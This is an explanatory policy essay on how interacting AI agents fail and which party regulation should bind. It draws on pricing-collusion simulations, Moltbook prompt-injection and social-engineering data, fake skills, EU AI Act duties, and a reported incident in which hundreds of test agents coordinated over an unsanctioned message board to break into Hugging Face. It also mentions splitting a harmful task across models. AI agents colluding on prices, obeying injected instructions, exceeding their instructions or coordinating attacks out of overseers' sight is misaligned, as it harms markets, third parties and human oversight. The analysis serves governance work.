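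The strongest models did better, which suggests that capability helps, so current models may well outperform those of 2024. But GovSim's agents knew who else was using the resource and could talk to them, advantages that separately deployed agents often lack. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a variation in which the prompt tells each agent how much everyone can take before the stock shrinks. In a real market, somebody would have to calculate that limit and announce it to every agent.

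Online services may be the first resources to suffer, because many of them work only when people lack the time to overuse them. Gilbert + Tobin give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. One such user is a nuisance, but a few thousand could leave restaurants fully booked with empty tables, even though each assistant did what its user asked. A restaurant could charge a deposit, but it couldn't tell from its own bookings whether the same person had also booked elsewhere.

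### Many agents reacting to one signal

A small disturbance can grow when many agents respond to it in the same way. Suppose the price of pump seals rises 5% above its usual level. Purchasing assistants interpret the rise as a sign of shortage and order early, and their orders push the price up again. The size of the disturbance after $n$ rounds is

$$d_n = d_0 \times (s \times k)^n$$

where $d_0$ is the first price change, $s$ is the share of buying agents that react and $k$ is the strength of their reaction. If each agent overreacts by half, then $k = 1.5$: were all of them to react, a 5% rise would lead to one of 7.5% in the next round.

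| Round | 80% of agents react | 50% of agents react |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 10.4% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 12.4% | 1.2% |

The disturbance grows when $s \times k$ is greater than 1 and shrinks when it is less. If agents overreact by half, the disturbance grows when more than two thirds of them react.

The calculation assumes that all agents buy equal amounts, that those who react see the same price at the same time, and that the others ignore it. It also assumes that the strength of the reaction stays constant and that nothing else moves the price. In practice, buyers run out of money, suppliers increase production and some traders bet against the rise, so prices wouldn't grow at this rate for long. The example shows why a market can behave differently as adoption rises, but it doesn't predict how far prices would move.

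The agents in the two columns are identical, so testing one alone would reveal $k$ but not $s$. A regulator would also need to know how many other buyers use agents that react the same way. The number of brands in the market may be misleading, because many agents will probably run on a few underlying models, as Gilbert + Tobin note. An update to one of those models could change the behaviour of thousands of agents overnight.

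Gilbert + Tobin's list of measures includes staggering those updates, which would keep a new fault from reaching every agent at once. Staggering the agents' reactions could also help. If only half of the reacting agents checked the price in each round, the multiplier in the first column would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 and the disturbance would die out. This holds only if agents respond to the current price. If they also react later to the price changes they missed, staggering would spread the pressure out without removing much of it.

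Speed matters because the formula measures time in rounds rather than days. Five rounds give people five weeks to notice the problem if buyers review prices weekly, but if agents review them every minute, the rounds are over before anyone has read an alert. The Flash Crash of 2010, in which US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, showed how fast this can happen with automated trading.

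A simulated market with agents on both sides could help researchers measure how strongly agents react to one another. In the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues, a formula represented the customers, whereas in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents search for businesses, question and negotiate with the businesses' agents, and pay. Microsoft built the environment to measure how much buyers and sellers gain and how vulnerable their agents are to manipulation and bias. It is open source, so researchers could use it to gradually raise the share of agents that run on one model and watch for a tipping point. But its customers and businesses are synthetic, so it can't show what share of real buyers would react.

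### False data and bad instructions on shared platforms

Agents that read the same website can pass on a problem without interacting. A false recall notice on an industry forum could lead many purchasing assistants to drop the same supplier. Prompt injection, in which someone writes text to be treated by a model as an instruction, can spread a problem further. If one agent repeats the text in its own post, the next agent to read it may follow it too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls this risk structural because one agent's output becomes another's input.

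The largest public example is Moltbook, a platform where AI agents post, comment and vote while people mainly watch. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from it over 72 hours at the end of January 2026. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counted 506 prompt injection attacks, about one for every 45 posts and comments.

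That count measures attempts, not how many agents obeyed. But some agents did act on what they read. Security researchers at Zenity Labs put links in Moltbook posts and recorded visits from agents that followed them. The Decoder reports that agents on the platform automatically loaded new, unverified posts every 30 minutes. A harmful post could therefore reach many of them before a person saw it.

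In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days. They classed 31.9% of attacks as social engineering, meaning manipulation through persuasion or deceit, and only 3.7% as prompt injection. Filters that look for hidden commands would therefore have missed most of the attacks. Hostile posts drew six times as much engagement as normal ones.

It is less clear whether agents or people were behind this engagement. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Fortune (2026) reports that the platform had no check to distinguish a real AI agent from a simple script. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people wrote the files that set each agent's personality and posting rules, and that some bypassed the platform's agent verification to run spam and injection campaigns.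 In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, researcher Michael Riegler also describes people manipulating the bots.

Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of what agents do when left alone, but better evidence of how quickly people will exploit a place where agents read each other's text, and of how little the number of accounts reveals about the number of people behind them. One person with 88 agents can make a false claim look widely accepted, and a purchasing assistant that counts independent confirmations would accept it. Moltbook's agents also had little at stake in each other's posts. Only 4.1% of their interactions were reciprocal by Zhang and colleagues' measure, so it is also poor evidence of how agents negotiate or trade.

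The platform can also be the source of false data. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a misconfigured database that let outsiders read and change everything on the site, including the agents' private messages. An attacker could have rewritten a post that agents already trusted. Labels showing who wrote each record would not have helped, because the attacker could have changed those too.

Shared tools spread problems in a similar way, and the effect can last longer. Many agents can install "skills", add-ons that give them new instructions or abilities. Fortune reports that attackers uploaded 14 fake skills to a shared library within days, and one reached the library's front page. An agent may ignore a harmful post, but it can keep using a harmful skill for every later task. Deployers that have never dealt with one another would share the same fault if their agents installed the same skill.

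### What existing remedies can reach

One objection is that these are all ordinary market failures. Shops matched each other's prices, fleets overfished and investors panicked together long before language models existed, and governments already have competition law, quotas and trading halts. The objection is right about the kind of failure, and some of these remedies should still work. In the simulations, adding competitors and reducing shared data usually lowered prices, as an economist would expect.

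Other remedies depend on conditions that agents change. Competition authorities look for communication between rivals, and most competition statutes don't prohibit a company from adopting pricing software on its own, as Clark and Ershov explain. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, an investigator would have found two firms that never communicated, each with an instruction to earn a profit. Asking the model beforehand whether it would collude might not have warned a merchant either, since ChatGPT answered that it would not when the researchers asked.

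Markets normally absorb some mistakes because buyers and sellers make different ones. Companies that rent the same model may make the same mistakes, which would weaken this protection. The models' speed also leaves authorities less time to act. A quota or trading halt still works if someone has the power to impose it before the damage is done, but Reid and colleagues note that open environments have no central authority to do so.

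Investigators can rerun an agent many times under the same conditions, which they can't do with a human sales manager. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that respond to every price cut with one of their own. The test would have to reproduce how the deployer runs the agent, because Bichler and colleagues found that the timing of an agent's decisions and the data it receives can determine whether prices stay high.

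## Choosing what a rule applies to

A combined system usually has no legal existence, so a rule about it has to bind some person or company. A regulator concerned about purchasing assistants could place duties on the developers of the models, the companies that build and use the finished product, or whoever runs the orchestrator. It could also place duties on the marketplace where agents interact, or on every firm that contributes to a bad market-wide result.

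*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why none of these choices is obviously right. Regulators normally assume that the party they hold responsible both knows the risks of an activity and can control them. In an AI supply chain, knowledge and control often belong to different companies. A developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how customers will use it, and the deployer who knows the use may never hear about the failures. Other risks arise only when components from two suppliers run together, so neither supplier could have found them alone.

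### The single model

A rule about models binds their developers, who can change a model's behaviour for every customer at once. It suits weaknesses that a model has in every product that uses it, such as filling an empty field with a plausible guess or obeying instructions hidden in a forum post. It is also fairly cheap to enforce, because few companies train leading models and each can spread the cost of testing over all its customers.

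But the developer can't see the other components, so it can't prevent a mismatch such as the two meanings of "deadline" in the purchasing example. A duty to disclose known weaknesses would probably help more than another test. Reed and colleagues think suppliers keep such knowledge to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. If the developer of the reader model had to disclose that the model tends to return one price when it finds two contracts, the integrator could require it to return both.

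A company can avoid a rule that applies to models by using one whose developer is outside the regulator's jurisdiction. If the rule covers only models above a certain level of capability, the company can also avoid it by combining several models that are each below that level.

### The finished system

Singapore and the UK have both concentrated on the companies that deploy agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance (for example, by restricting its tools and data), keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help end users act responsibly. It is voluntary, but organisations are still responsible under Singapore's general law for what their agents do.

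The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is made up of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator and the communications regulator, Ofcom. On 30 October 2026, the four regulators issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The statement creates no new duties, but the statutes it refers to are binding. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring these agents to market.

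The CMA (2026) applied the same approach when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November. It said that Muse is subject to the same consumer rules as any other product: customers must get clear information that doesn't mislead them or omit anything important, and the terms must be fair. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) is guidance for businesses whose agents answer customers, process refunds or recommend products. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) has a wider audience, since it sets expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

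Much of this would not help the manufacturer that uses the purchasing assistant, because a company that buys pump seals is not a consumer. The supplier's chatbot would have to comply with consumer law when it deals with a private customer, but mostly not when it deals with the purchasing assistant. Competition and data protection law would still apply to both companies.

A rule written for business systems could do more. The integrator can see the instructions and messages that pass between the orchestrator and the reader, and it can add required fields or a final check. The manufacturer can see the requests and the orders, and it can set spending limits or replace the product. Together they can prevent most of the failures that arise inside a product, including misread handoffs and shared records that become inaccurate over time. But they can't change the supplier's agent, and they don't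 know how many other buyers use the same model.

The main drawback is that a regulator would have to supervise thousands of integrators and deployers instead of a handful of developers, and many integrators and deployers would struggle to test a model. Reed and colleagues point out that the companies that adapt models for particular uses are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers, although harm usually occurs in the settings they adapt the models for.

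These rules are also easy to avoid on paper. If they apply only to systems that act without human approval, the manufacturer can have a clerk click "approve" on 200 orders a day. Reed and colleagues describe the risk that people in this position stop exercising judgement and accept what the system suggests. An integrator could also sell the orchestrator and the reader separately and leave the customer to connect them, so no company has sold a finished system. A regulator could then treat whoever connects the components as the integrator, but that might be a manufacturer with no software engineers.

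### The orchestrator and its operator

Hacker and Holweg argue for regulating the orchestration layer. The company that runs an orchestrator is best placed to observe a designed interaction. It can record which component received which instruction, check the final order against the employee's request, and stop the task. In the purchasing example, that company is the integrator if it hosts the software for its customers, or the manufacturer if it runs the software itself.

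When an integrator sells a fixed product, a rule for orchestrators adds little to a rule for finished systems. It adds more when an orchestrator can bring in other agents while it works. Suppose the purchasing assistant uses A2A to find a freight company's agent and asks it to compare delivery routes. The combined system now includes a component the integrator never tested. Reed and colleagues list the ability to recruit other AI systems as a defining feature of agentic AI, and they warn that some recruits may be untrustworthy. The orchestrator's operator can still decide which agents may join, what data they receive and how much they may spend.

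The operator could also have to decide in advance which of its agents prevails in a dispute. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) ask what the chain of command is when an organisation's own agents conflict. If the manufacturer's orchestrator tries to place an order and its budgeting agent rejects it, someone needs to have decided beforehand that the rejection stands.

This approach doesn't work for accidental interactions, which have no orchestrator. It is also limited in a negotiation between two companies, because each operator sees the messages exchanged but not how the other side's agent arrived at its offer. Its drawbacks include storing detailed records, which may contain trade secrets and personal data, and running checks that slow each task down.

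An integrator might try to avoid the rule by building a chain in which each component passes its work directly to the next. A regulator can prevent this by defining the operator as whoever decides which component acts next. In a fixed chain, the operator is the company that wrote the sequence.

### The platform or protocol where agents meet

A marketplace operator can see both sides of a negotiation and set terms for everyone who takes part. If the purchasing assistant and the sales agent met on a marketplace, its operator could require each agent to identify its principal and could exclude agents that cause trouble. The maintainers of a protocol such as A2A have less control. They can change the message format, but they don't carry the messages, so they can't monitor or stop them.

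According to Blycha and colleagues, current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly granted its authority. They propose a registry that ties each AI system to an identified legal person.

A US Senate bill would create a more limited form of registration. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. It focuses on agents that consumers use for shopping and similar tasks, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes three main sets of obligations:

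- Platforms would have to let a user's chosen agent act with the same access as the user, on fair and non-discriminatory terms. They could not favour their own agents.
- Companies that provide agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could remove them from the register.
- Agents and their providers would owe users duties that the users could not waive. These include protecting data, following instructions, avoiding self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and keeping records that an auditor can check.

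The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act*, which summarizes an earlier draft of the bill, describes access rules that apply to "certain large online platforms". The rules would therefore probably not cover a direct negotiation between the manufacturer and the supplier. The bill is not yet law. It was before a Senate committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

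The bill's sponsor wants new companies to be able to compete with the largest technology firms, and the bill only partly addresses failures between agents. The records and identity checks would help an investigator, but the duties to users address a separate risk, that an agent may favour the company that supplies it. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) supports a duty of loyalty for this reason and notes that developers and deployers currently don't have to disclose their conflicts of interest.

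An agent that is loyal to its user can still harm other people, as with the assistant that reserved every restaurant in town. The bill's duty to avoid foreseeable harm might cover such third parties, depending on how the FTC and the courts interpret it. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user and who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority.

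Platform rules burden both agent providers and platforms. Agent providers have to register and show that they comply, which is harder for a startup than for a large company. Platforms have to maintain a separate entrance for agents, and having to admit them may give attackers more ways in. Some agents will avoid the entrance. An agent that controls its user's browser can look like the user to the platform, and the bill does not address this design. Two agents can also leave the marketplace and deal with each other directly.

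### The outcome in a market or population

A rule can also apply to a result, such as a shortage, a gap in loan approvals or a price well above the competitive level, whatever models the firms used. Such a rule can cover interactions that nobody designed. Suppose a supplier has 20,000 pump seals, and the AI assistants of 100 manufacturers each order 400 on the morning of a shortage notice. Each order is 2% of the stock, which looks harmless, but together the orders are twice the stock. To prevent the shortage, a limit on each buyer's order would have to be below 200 seals, and no manufacturer has the information to work that out.

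Competition law is the closest existing model, although it mostly prohibits the conduct that leads to high prices rather than the prices themselves. The UK's Competition Act 1998 bans agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a company can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to pay damages.

A company can't escape this law by letting an agent set its prices. According to the law firm Bristows, the CMA stated in March 2026 that businesses are responsible for an agent's conduct as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Bristows advises companies to understand how the system works, monitor what it does and intervene quickly if it might distort competition. The CMA also published a blog post that month, *AI and collusion* (2026), about the risks of pricing algorithms.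 The post has no legal force, but it shows companies how the authority is likely to apply the law.

The CMA is already using that law against shared pricing tools. TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law* describes an investigation into whether hotels shared sensitive information, including prices, through a tool run by the data company CoStar. The CMA is investigating CoStar as well as the hotels. This shows that an authority can pursue the supplier of a common tool together with its users, though an investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing.

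The law is harder to apply to tacit collusion. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* reports that the CMA has identified a risk of agents colluding even where the people behind them made no explicit agreement. Identifying this risk does not make such behaviour illegal.

In this case, the UK's CMA can also use the Enterprise Act 2002 to investigate a whole market and impose remedies if some feature of it harms competition, without showing that any company broke the law. It could, for example, restrict the sharing of live price data among rival suppliers of pump seals. This power is a true outcome rule, but an investigation typically takes more than a year, and pricing agents may reach high prices much sooner.

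An authority also has to estimate what the outcome should have been. It needs data from many companies, and it may mistake a real rise in costs for collusion. Firms can respond by staying just under a measured limit or by moving the increase to an unmeasured charge, such as delivery. Bristows lists price, discounts, search ranking, quality and the division of customers as matters where an agent's decisions carry the highest risk. An authority that monitored only the list price of pump seals could miss the other four.

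### Thresholds for groups of agents

Regulators often want a duty to apply only above some threshold, so that small or harmless systems avoid compliance costs. A threshold for a single model can miss what several models can do together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) argues that very general abilities may first appear in groups of agents with complementary skills, and that safety work therefore has to look beyond individual agents. Hammond and colleagues list a similar idea, emergent agency, among their risk factors. Combining models can also allow more misuse, since a person can divide a harmful task among models that each receive only a harmless-looking part.

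Suppose a hazardous task has three steps. Model A succeeds at them 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, while model B succeeds 20%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chances of completing the whole task are

$$A: 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \approx 8\% \qquad B: 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.9 \approx 5\%$$

An orchestrator that gives the first two steps to A and the third to B succeeds in

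$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 73\%$$

of attempts. A rule for models that complete the task more than half the time would exempt both A and B, although together they are well above the limit.

The calculation leaves out the handoffs, where real systems lose some accuracy, so a regulator would have to measure joint capability instead of calculating it. Testing every combination is impractical because twenty models form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before anyone varies the tools or instructions. A workable rule would probably cover only the combinations that a company sells or runs under one orchestrator, leaving out groups that form by accident.

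The number of agents may matter as much as the variety of models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine, citing an investigation by the evaluator METR, reports that more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 carried out the attack. All of them ran on one developer's models, so a rule that covered only combinations of different developers' models would not have applied. A single agent might also have succeeded, but the incident suggests that a threshold should account for how many agents can communicate with each other.

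Other thresholds could depend on the market. A regulator could impose stricter duties as the share of buyers whose agents overreact approaches the level at which price changes start to grow. Individual manufacturers could not apply such a threshold because they don't know what their competitors use.

A group of 40 experts discussed the wider problem at a 2026 workshop in Paris, which the Cooperative AI Foundation held with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The resulting memo is called *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*. It sets out five areas for action, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* of September 2026 explains:

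- Identify: give agents standard IDs and keep registries of models, so that investigators can establish who is accountable.
- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude or give in to manipulation.
- Monitor: watch systems continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed of the agents.
- Report: collect reports of incidents before they grow into wider failures.
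- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward careful behaviour.

The memo is non-binding advice. Its five areas are also tasks that still need to be assigned. A marketplace is well placed to check agents' identities, for example, while an integrator can test its own product more easily than an outsider can. The foundation held an online seminar on assigning these tasks on 10 September. The announcement, Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), asks which actors are best placed to carry out each action and how governments, industry and researchers should coordinate their responsibilities.

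The unit a threshold applies to must also differ by task. An agent might need an ID if it can spend money or sign contracts, whereas the need for joint testing depends on what a group of agents can do together. A single threshold for all five areas would either require thousands of harmless agents to be registered or leave some dangerous combinations untested.

### Existing general law or new rules

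General law already applies, so a competition authority doesn't need to decide whether a program is an "agent" or an "orchestrator" before it investigates the companies that use it. New definitions can also miss designs that people already use, as S. 5051 does with agents that control a browser. General law doesn't favour one technology over another, so a supplier gains nothing by replacing a language model with older pricing software.

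Reed and colleagues doubt that existing regulation can continue unchanged, because autonomous systems can surprise the firms that use them and regulators often judge the result only after something has gone wrong. They would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but extend duties to developers and integrators, according to how much each contributes to a risk, knows about it and can prevent it. (Microsoft, which sells AI services itself, funded the research. The proposal would add to the duties of companies like it.)

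Blycha and colleagues are less willing to accept surprise as an excuse. Published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, so a company should expect such harm even if it can't predict the particular act. On this view, negligence law already gives the manufacturer a reason to limit what its assistant can spend, and the threat of liability can partly substitute for a rule. But Blycha and colleagues also want a new registry, because they think courts are too slow to trace who was behind each agent.

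General law should be adequate when one identifiable company could have prevented the harm, for example by giving a purchasing assistant a spending limit. It is weaker when no single company has the information or powers needed to prevent the harm. Consumer and competition law don't oblige the reader's developer to warn the integrator about a weakness, or the supplier to test its agent with the manufacturer's. EU law, however, already imposes some duties to share information along the supply chain.

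New rules therefore seem most justified for disclosure between suppliers, the identification of agents that can make binding commitments, and the power to slow or halt a market where agents react to one another. There is less reason for a new law against agents misleading customers or fixing prices, since the law already forbids companies to do so.

### Matching failures to targets

Rules for most failures need a main target, where someone can prevent the problem, and a second target to cover what they can't see or change. The last column gives examples of what a rule could require.

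| Failure | Main target | Second target | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread handoff inside a product | Finished system | Single model | The integrator adds a required field for the seal size; the reader's developer discloses known weaknesses |
| Error that passes from stage to stage | Orchestrator | Finished system | The operator checks each order against the employee's request before sending it |
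| False agreement between models | Finished system | Single model | The integrator measures how often the actual pair makes the same mistake |
| Shared record that drifts from the truth | Finished system | Platform, if several companies use the record | The manufacturer labels estimated prices and records their source |
| Untrustworthy agent that joins during a task | Orchestrator | Platform | The operator limits the data and money a new agent can reach |
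| Negotiation that ends badly for both sides | Platform | Finished system | The marketplace sets common terms and a time limit |
| False data or hidden instructions on a shared site | Platform | Single model | The site removes harmful posts; developers test whether models obey them |
| Prices above the competitive level | Market outcome | Platform | The authority limits the sharing of live price data among suppliers |
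| Shortage or price spike from many similar reactions | Market outcome | Platform | The marketplace rations seals or pauses orders when demand jumps |
| Unequal results across a population | Market outcome | Finished system | A lender monitors approval rates for each group across all its components |
| Hazardous ability that only a group has | Orchestrator | Single model | The operator tests the group before giving it new tools or more agents |

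## Applying the EU AI Act to a combined system

EU law already imposes some of the duties that a rule for combined systems might contain. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems. It has no separate rules for combined systems, so a regulator has to classify each part of such a system under the existing categories to determine who owes which duty.

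Few of these rules apply to the purchasing assistant. For comparison, suppose the integrator also sells a tool that screens job applicants. The document reader extracts qualifications from CVs, a skills-test agent from another company scores the applicants' answers, and the orchestrator ranks the applicants for the manufacturer's personnel department.

### Models and systems

The large language models behind the orchestrator, the reader and the supplier's sales agent count as general-purpose models under the Act because they can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A small model that could only extract fields from documents probably would not qualify, and its developer would then have no duties under this part of the Act.

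The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU and can spread along the supply chain. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model falls into this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations or if the Commission designates it. The compute threshold applies to each model separately. If two models each took $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, their total of $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ exceeds the threshold, but neither model does, regardless of what they can do together.

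A model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The orchestrator and the reader are sold as one product, so together they form an AI system. The supplier's sales agent is another. The two negotiating systems are probably not a single system under the Act, because its duties begin when someone puts a system on the market or into service, and nobody has done that with the pair.

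The Act doesn't mention agents. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, says the definitions of a system and a model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", though it calls the Commission's views on agents "only preliminary". It also says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers whether to designate that model. Nannini and colleagues agree that an agent meets every element of the definition of an AI system. They point out that an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated objects, the model and the system, which can have different providers.

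### When a use is high-risk

Most duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law regulates, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose appears on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure.

Buying pump seals is not on the list, but the integrator still has to follow a transparency rule. If the purchasing assistant writes to a human salesperson, the salesperson must be able to learn that the assistant is an AI. This rule protects people, so it doesn't appear to require the assistant to identify itself to the supplier's chatbot.

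The Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, so the integrator has to manage the tool's risks, document how it works, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. Before selling the tool, the integrator also has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether these requirements are met.

Products with many uses are harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. Personnel officers rank applicants themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether this use makes the assistant high-risk. A provider can exempt a system that only prepares for a human assessment, unless it profiles people, but an authority can overrule the provider's classification.

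According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses consistently in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if the provider's other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An integrator that advertised its orchestrator as "an assistant for every department" might therefore have a high-risk product without intending to.

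An agent can also enter a high-risk area by itself. If a manager asks a general assistant to "find us a warehouse clerk by May", the assistant might collect CVs and rank them. Schnurr notes that the Act's rule on changes of purpose fits such cases badly, because it assumes that a company made a deliberate choice.

### Who becomes the provider

The integrator is initially the provider of both products, but Article 25 can transfer this role to another company. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page gives the current wording, including changes made in July 2026 by an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

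A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Schnurr uses a retailer's screening tool as an example, and most of the cases below adapt it to the manufacturer.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer uses the purchasing assistant to rank job applicants | The manufacturer becomes the provider, because it has changed the purpose |
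| The manufacturer resells the screening tool under its own name | The manufacturer becomes the provider, though a contract can divide the duties differently |
| The manufacturer adds video analysis and uses the tool for internal promotions | Probably a substantial modification, so the manufacturer becomes the provider |
| The manufacturer lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using the tool's own settings | Unclear, because the risk may change although the software does not |
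| The manufacturer retrains the tool every year on recent applications | Depends on whether the original assessment covered retraining |
| The integrator replaces the underlying model with a newer version | Depends on whether the original assessment covered the replacement; if it is substantial, the integrator needs a new assessment |

An integrator has a reason to describe future changes broadly in the original assessment, because doing so spares it repeated assessments. A regulator should therefore check that the integrator tested the range of changes it described.

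The definition works less well when several systems depend on each other. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Another uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the alarm system's output to allocate beds.

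The first vendor then releases an update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had planned for such updates, so this one is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system's vendor tested it on scores with a different distribution, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. The risk to patients has changed even though probably no company has made a substantial modification.

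Schnurr suggests that authorities could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. For the hospital, such a check would have to cover all four systems together. Schnurr finds it unclear which vendor or operator would be responsible for the combined system under the Act.

A separate test applies to companies that modify a model rather than a system. Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that a company above the threshold has duties only for its modification. If the reader's model took $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, the integrator would have to use about $10^{24}$ to reach the threshold. Adapting the model to read invoices would normally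 take a tiny fraction of that. The Commission expects few companies to become model providers this way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*.

This threshold measures training, so it misses much of what integrators do. Connecting two models, giving them tools or rewriting their instructions requires no training but can change their behaviour more than retraining would. The Act takes these changes into account only at the system level, where most duties depend on the use being high-risk.

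### What developers must tell integrators

Article 53 applies whether or not the final use is high-risk, so it covers the purchasing assistant too. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators up-to-date documentation of a model's capabilities and limits. The documentation must also cover the format of the model's inputs and outputs and how the model works with outside software. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model has systemic risk.

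The limits that the reader model's developer must disclose might include the model's tendency to return one price for two contracts. But this duty covers one model at a time. The developer doesn't have to find out how often its model makes the same mistakes as the orchestrator's model, and it may not know which models an integrator has combined.

An integrator that receives poor documentation can complain to the Commission. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese news outlet Yicai, describes a complaint channel specifically for companies that build on general-purpose models.

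The requirements for passing information about failures back to the original provider are weaker. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to inform that provider. A developer that sells access to thousands of customers may therefore never learn that one of them has turned its general assistant into a recruitment tool.

### What agreements with suppliers must cover

The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it. Under Article 25(4), the agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For the screening tool, the integrator could ask the skills-test company for:

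- error rates for different groups of applicants
- access to the agent for testing
- notice before each update
- records of how the agent reached its scores
- help with reporting serious incidents under Article 73.

The Act doesn't prescribe this list. In the companion paper *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) argues that suppliers should only have to meet requests tied to a specific legal duty, and that an integrator can justify asking for more if the component strongly influences the system's risks. The Act allows the Commission's AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for contracts between suppliers and integrators.

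When a company takes over as provider by changing a system, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The Digital Omnibus added this list. The original provider owes none of it if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If the purchasing assistant's contract ruled out high-risk uses, a manufacturer that used the assistant to rank applicants would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the integrator's help.

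Article 25(4) has no such opt-out. Schnurr finds it unclear which rule prevails when a supplier has forbidden high-risk uses but its system becomes a component of a high-risk system. The article exempts open-source tools and components, but not open-source general-purpose models.

The text also doesn't settle how far up the supply chain the agreements must reach. Suppose the screening tool has four direct suppliers, and each relies on three others. If the integrator needs an agreement with every company, it must negotiate 16 agreements. If information passes along the chain instead, the integrator negotiates four and each supplier negotiates three.

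Schnurr prefers the chain because an integrator can't sign a contract with a company it can't identify. This seems more practical, but each supplier could leave out something important, and Article 25(4) specifies little about what suppliers owe one another. Schnurr would also limit the duty to companies that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, which would suit large suppliers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all members of CERRE, were among those that supported or contributed to the series, although the think tank states that they are not responsible for its contents.

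### Two finished systems without a contract

The company using the purchasing assistant and the supplier using the sales agent have no written agreement. The Act doesn't require one, because neither use is high-risk and neither company supplies a component to the other. It also doesn't require them to agree on what "deadline" means, test their agents together or warn each other about updates. Most of the remaining duties under the Act fall on the models' developers.

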